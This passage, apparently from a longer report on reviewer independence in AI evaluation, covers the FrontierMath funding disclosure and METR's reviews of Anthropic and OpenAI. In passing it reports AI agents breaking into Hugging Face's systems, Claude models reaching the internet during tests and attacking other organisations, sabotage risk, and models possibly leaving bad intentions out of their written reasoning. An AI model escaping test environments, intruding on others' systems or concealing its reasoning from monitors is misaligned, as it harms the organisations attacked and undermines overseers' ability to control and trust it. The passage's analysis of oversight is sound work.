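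That same day Epoch AI updated its paper with a sentence thanking OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark." The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. The connection became widely known only in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. By 21 January Fortune had covered it in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), which called it a scandal.

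Besides giving money, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had the questions and solutions, except for a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used the data at all to guide o3's development.

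Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 launch. But it had always been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It told some of them, though not systematically, and didn't name the company. According to the LessWrong post, contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems, to keep them from leaking.

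Carina Hong, a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, said six significant contributors had confirmed to her that they didn't know about OpenAI's exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025).

### What the tie did and what the delay did

OpenAI's access would have been a problem even if Epoch AI had announced it on the first day. The company could run experimental models on the problems as often as it liked, while competitors had to wait for Epoch AI to test theirs. Some commenters on the LessWrong post argued that frequent scores for small experimental models would speed up AI development far more than one score for a finished model. Epoch AI also had a reason to keep OpenAI happy, because OpenAI was commissioning harder problems from it. Unlike disclosure,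 equal access for every company would have made the test fairer, and so would a finished set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

The delay did separate harm, most directly to the mathematicians, who didn't know they were working for OpenAI and so couldn't refuse. Some might also have asked for more money. The LessWrong post's author noted that many people will accept less from a non-profit than from a project commissioned by OpenAI. The delay also harmed readers. In November the technology site Ars Technica had reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them, and for six weeks readers had no reason to think OpenAI was an exception. One commenter wrote that only the concealment bothered them, not the money or the access.

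The December acknowledgement fixed little of this, because "support" could mean many things and doesn't suggest that the supporter owns the answers. A disclosure that names a funder should also state what the funder received in return.

Even a fully informed reader would have struggled to tell how much OpenAI's access had helped o3. Epoch AI published its own test results in April 2025 (on the 18th, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*), and o3 scored about 10 percent, some 15 points below OpenAI's own figure. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the tie. *Nobody’s Perfect* reports that Epoch AI suggested OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different version of the problem set. Still, Epoch AI published a result that was awkward for a company that had paid it, which is some evidence that the money hadn't corrupted its testing.

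Knowing who paid for the benchmark would not have revealed its ordinary mistakes either. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42 percent of problems. Those errors also affected the scores of companies with no tie to Epoch AI. This lends some support to Kesselheim and colleagues' concern that readers might attend to funding at the expense of quality.

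Epoch AI quickly admitted its mistake after critics raised it. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder and insisted on being open with contributors. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. It now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists its later work for OpenAI and discloses that it invests in AI and semiconductor stocks. The page gives exact amounts for most large donations, including $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but no amount for OpenAI.

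Epoch AI has also changed its terms. For *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer collection of unsolved problems, it offers paid access to the programs that check solutions and commits to granting that access uniformly, with no exclusive deals. This goes further than better disclosure because it removes the advantage that readers would otherwise have to correct for.

### Uses that don't depend on readers' arithmetic

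Disclosure can still be useful when most readers adjust badly, because a few people will investigate. The LessWrong author started from one sentence in an acknowledgement and compared it with earlier versions of the paper. Commenters then asked questions that revealed the verbal agreement and the unfinished set of 50 problems. The studies of FDA votes also relied on members' declarations. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, count this kind of oversight among the benefits of disclosure, although their own experiments examine its drawbacks.

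People may also avoid a tie if they know they will have to declare it. Loewenstein and colleagues point to research on public disclosures, such as health and safety warnings, in which any benefits came more often from changes by those who had to disclose than by readers. If Epoch AI had needed to name OpenAI when recruiting mathematicians, it might have lost some of them, which would have given it a strong reason to insist on different terms. Cain warns that people may also try to evade a disclosure rule, going to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it.

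A written disclosure also leaves a record that people can use later. OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was verbal, and several commenters urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help much, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its word. Another commenter replied that OpenAI would face greater legal risk if a whistleblower showed it had broken a written promise rather than a verbal one.

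## Are there enough independent reviewers?

An editor who doubts that readers will correct for a reviewer's ties can look for a reviewer who has none. The number of such reviewers depends on the size of the field and on which ties the editor counts.

Suppose 40 experts could judge a paper on monitoring. Sixty percent of them share the authors' main funder, 25 percent have written a paper with one of the authors, 20 percent have been colleagues of one, and 15 percent are close friends of one. If these ties fall independently, the number of experts with none is

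40 × 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 8

The editor could get more reviewers by ignoring one kind of tie:

| Ties that disqualify a reviewer | Experts left |
|---|---|
| All four | 8 |
| All except close friendship | 10 |
| All except having been colleagues | 10 |
| All except co-authorship | 11 |
| All except a shared funder | 20 |

Ignoring any one of the personal ties brings back three people at most, while ignoring the shared funder brings back twelve.

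In practice ties overlap, because when a foundation funds a research group, the group's members become colleagues, co-authors and friends. If personal ties exist only between people who share the funder, 16 of the 40 experts have no ties. The funder rule then excludes everyone the other three rules would exclude, so an editor could keep only that rule without admitting a friend or co-author.

The editor can also count a shared funder as a conflict only when it pays a large part of the reviewer's income. If half of the 24 people who share the funder get less than a tenth of their income from it, ignoring those ties leaves about 14 experts in the independent case. This seems better than a flat ban, though it requires reviewers to report amounts. Nobody knows the real percentages for AI safety because public accounts of its funding are incomplete.

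### Subfields with too few people

Many topics have fewer than forty experts. Arb Research estimates how many full-time staff work on some lines of research, and the table applies the invented percentages to those estimates. The table is only a rough guide, because ties differ between subfields and several part-time researchers can make up one full-time post.

| Line of work | Estimated staff | No ties of any kind | No personal ties |
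|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether models could copy themselves and escape control | 10–20 | 2–4 | 5–10 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 10–50 | 2–10 | 5–26 |
| Testing honesty, flattery and resistance to shutdown | 20–50 | 4–10 | 10–26 |
| Attacking current models to find weaknesses | Over 100 | Over 20 | Over 50 |
| Adjusting models' outputs during and after training | Over 500 | Over 100 | Over 250 |

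At these percentages, a topic needs about 15 experts besides the authors to supply three reviewers with no ties, and about 25 to supply five. Small groups can differ widely from these averages by chance. A topic with ten experts would have fewer than three without ties about two times in three, and some of those would be too busy to review.

The field of self-copying research is probably too small for any strict rule on conflicts of interest. Arb Research lists only one funder for it, the UK government's AI Security Institute, so a ban on shared funders might exclude nearly everyone. An editor would do better to choose a reviewer from a neighbouring topic and let the specialists explain the facts.

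The problem in the largest line of work is that most researchers work for a few competing companies. An OpenAI engineer might share no funder, friend or co-author with an Anthropic team and still gain if the team's paper looked bad. The count of experts without ties would include that engineer unless the editor added a rule about competitors.

Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by around 20 percent a year. At that rate, if the share of experts without ties stayed the same, their number would rise from 8 to about 17 in four years. But the newcomers would also write papers, so each reviewer would have as much to read as before. Growth helps most in the smallest subfields. A topic with ten experts would pass 15 in a little over two years, and could then expect to find three reviewers without ties for an important paper.

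### Independent of what?

A reviewer with no ties to the authors can simply read a published paper. Unpublished company research is harder to review, because the reviewer needs the company's permission to see it and may need permission to write about it.

It therefore helps to ask separately whether reviewers depend on the reviewed party's money, whether it controls what they see and publish, whether they are close to its staff, and whether they share its view of AI. A tenured logician who thinks the danger is imaginary might be independent in all four ways but never be given access to the company. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, often gets access, and its published reviews show how a reviewer can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

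METR is funded mainly by donations. It states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. If Anthropic's staff do give away large fortunes, this rule will keep METR's budget from depending on Anthropic's share price. AI companies do, however, give METR free use of their models.

Refusing the companies' money has a cost. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies on pay because it must hire people who might otherwise work there. Donors have been willing to cover the expense, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

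A rule against taking company money leaves some indirect ties in place. METR thanks individual donors from Jane Street, a trading firm that Arb Research lists among Anthropic's funders. These donors may have no personal stake in Anthropic, and as one group among many supporters, they probably have little influence. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and money from Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, so it shares funders with many other people in the field.

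### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning, including how far Anthropic could trust its own tests of the models' intentions.

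METR saw the full report, internal documents and written answers to a list of questions. To check those answers, it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview offers only mild reassurance. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

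METR's questions still led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model may learn to leave bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An outsider with no access could not have asked for those details.

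A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic check METR's review before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood the check as a way to protect secrets, not to approve conclusions. The earlier exchange of drafts affected the review more. A previous version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had fixed problems that METR pointed out. This improved Anthropic's report, but readers who saw only the final review would think the original argument was stronger than it was. METR disclosed the earlier numbers in a footnote.

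METR handled this better the next year. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It published two versions, one assessing Anthropic's report as first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the first. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

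This is fairly blunt criticism of a company whose cooperation METR needs. But METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times, so neither review shows what METR would do if it thought a model was too dangerous. Such a disagreement would strain the relationship much more than a complaint about a survey.

METR's relationship with Anthropic is also becoming long. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

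### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI control. They described their terms in unusual detail in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which makes a comparison with the first Anthropic review possible:

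| | Anthropic's risk report, 2025 | OpenAI incident, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from the company | None, under METR's general policy | None, but about $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Access | Full report, internal documents, one formal employee interview | Six days on site, about 1,300 records of agents' work, talks with nine researchers |
| Scope | The arguments in Anthropic's report | Seven agreed questions, for dates that OpenAI chose |
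| Company's power over the text | Review under a confidentiality agreement | Could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the work |
| Effect on the text | No changes from the final check | Redactions, and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone |

METR and Redwood Research published the same investigation alongside OpenAI's report on the rogue AI attack on Hugging Face. Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is its copy of the text, and Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was contracting with METR for the work. METR has since listed him among its technical staff. Forlini's Fortune article, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), described the two publications as reports from two independent research firms, so readers could have mistaken one opinion for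 two.

OpenAI's control over the work matters more here than the money. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The investigation's scope excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI also allowed the investigators to quote no more than thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained over a hundred.

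OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators described the gaps in this material, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. The investigators then traced 100 randomly chosen agent messages to their senders and concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. A reviewer who depends on a company for data can sometimes test whether the company has left much out.

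The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The records were far too long to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also been involved in the incident, for most of the analysis. METR warned that the model's analysis was often unreliable and that it had to rely on it heavily. METR presented this as a problem of accuracy, but it is also a problem of independence, since the company under review made the model. Another company's model might have made different mistakes, though OpenAI could reasonably have objected to showing its confidential records to a competitor.

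METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few reviewers admit this much. The footnote discloses the tie and the likely direction of its influence, as Ines Calder's imaginary disclosure did, but it doesn't identify the passages affected, so readers can't tell where to be more sceptical.

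Donations cannot remove this pressure, because even an organisation that has $71 million and does not need OpenAI's money still needs OpenAI to give it access for future reviews.

The three investigators' social ties are harder to assess because the opening pages cover payment, scope and relations with companies, but not friendships or previous jobs. Greenblatt's mixed ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, could bias him in either direction. METR's policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not mitigate, so METR judges which conflicts qualify.

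Shared beliefs probably push reviewers in the opposite direction from their working relationship with OpenAI. METR exists to study whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one investigator on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". People who already fear a loss of control may see more purpose in an agent's odd messages than a sceptic would. The two pressures don't cancel out, because they affect different passages. A worried reviewer might exaggerate what the agents intended, while a reviewer who wants to be invited back might go easy on OpenAI's supervision. It would have been useful for a sceptical outside engineer to read the passages about the agents' intentions, and for someone with no hope of a return visit to read those about supervision.

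### What evaluators mean by "independent"

METR bans company payments, but accepting them can also be a respectable policy. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as in larger and more established industries. It accepts fees from the companies it evaluates, never makes them depend on the outcome, and recuses staff with a financial interest. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025, Anthropic for a small pilot in 2024, and METR for help with a software engineering benchmark. If an editor wanted Epoch AI to check METR's work, Epoch AI would also need to declare the payment from METR.

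An evaluator's fee can affect its findings even when the fee doesn't depend on them. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year from a company and thinks a harsh report would add 20 percentage points to the chance of losing the contract. A harsh report would then cost it an expected $60,000 in next year's income, which an evaluator with ten such clients can bear more easily than one with two. METR has no fee to lose, which removes one reason to be lenient, but it could still lose access, which a company can withdraw just as easily.

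The day before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, it published a description of the full access outside investigators need after an incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, this includes running every model involved, seeing complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR got only part of that access at OpenAI. Accepting the limits was defensible, because METR had also said that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and it published within about six weeks of the attack. It would not have been defensible to call the result an independent investigation without describing those limits.

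The terms vary widely between projects. The companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its industry-level text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. In July 2026, about ten weeks after publishing the report, METR accepted OpenAI's power to redact.

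In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate several incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* quotes the company as granting "wide-ranging access", including to records from outside the period of the incidents, which is broader than OpenAI's fixed dates. The agreement led to the disclosure of a fourth incident before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic, while collecting records to share, found some that its own AI-assisted search had missed. A request from any competent outsider might have had this effect, whatever the outsider's ties or opinions.

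All of these arrangements were voluntary, so the company chose its investigator and could choose differently next time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents, and suggested requiring this by law after sufficiently serious incidents. A legal requirement would address the pressure METR described, because a company could no longer punish an investigator by refusing the next investigation.

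Such a law would have to define who is independent enough to investigate. Excluding everyone who had received anything of value from an AI company would disqualify METR, which has received free credits, while excluding only people the company had paid would still admit a reviewer whose text the company could rewrite. The law would be more useful if it required separate answers about money, access, control of the text and personal ties, and had someone other than the company choose among the candidates.

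### Ways to enlarge the pool

More money for reviewing would not by itself produce more reviewers without ties. In the example of 40 experts, 12 have no tie except the shared funder. Paying one of them from a neutral fund to review a paper doesn't help much, because the main funder still pays for the rest of that person's work. To remove the tie, the neutral fund would have to pay the person's whole salary.

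Three full-time reviewers at $250,000 each would cost $750,000 a year. An endowment of about $19 million could cover that indefinitely by spending 4 percent a year. The endowment would be roughly a quarter of what METR raised in six months, and it would increase the number of experts without ties from 8 to 11. The reviewers would no longer depend on future grants, but they would also stop doing research and might gradually lose touch with it.

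A fund pooled from many donors needs less money at the start but has to keep raising more. If the field's main funder supplies most of the money, reviewers and the researchers they review will still depend on the same funder. The fund could cap each donor's contribution at a fifth of the total.

Recruiting from nearby disciplines would add more reviewers. Suppose an editor finds 20 statisticians, security engineers and accident investigators who understand enough to check the paper, and 18 of them have no ties. The pool of independent reviewers would grow from 8 to 26, although the newcomers could judge the soundness of the work better than its importance. Hiring them need not cost much. At an assumed $2,000 each per day, three people working on site for six days would cost $36,000, less than a tenth of the value of the computing credits that METR and Redwood used at OpenAI.

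Companies have a legitimate reason to keep the group of reviewers small when the material is secret, since each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. In August 2026 METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company could also use this risk as an excuse to admit only reviewers it likes. A state-of-the-field review doesn't have this problem because it covers published work.

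Reviewers from other countries are most useful for published work. Arb Research notes that academic AI safety research in China is growing. An American company might never show those researchers its internal records, but an editor could send them its papers. They may also depend less on the foundations that fund American and British work. Working in another country doesn't guarantee financial independence, though. METR, a Californian organisation, receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a contract with the European AI Office. An editor should ask foreign reviewers the same questions about funding as everyone else.

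Fixed terms would protect reviewers once they are appointed, because someone with a single five-year term has no reason to please anyone to get it renewed. But they will still need a job afterwards, and the companies they have reviewed are obvious employers, so they may feel pressure to please those companies in the fifth year. It would help to hire people who are on leave from a university or near the end of their careers, and to pay the others for a year after their term in which they may not join a company they reviewed.

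Terms could also limit how long one organisation reviews the same company, but familiarity is useful. In its 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research argument, METR drew on confidential information from an earlier review, which a newcomer would not have had. Before the change, the outgoing and incoming organisations could both review the same report and write their verdicts separately. The newcomer would learn how the company works, and readers could compare its verdict with that of an organisation that had reviewed the company for years.
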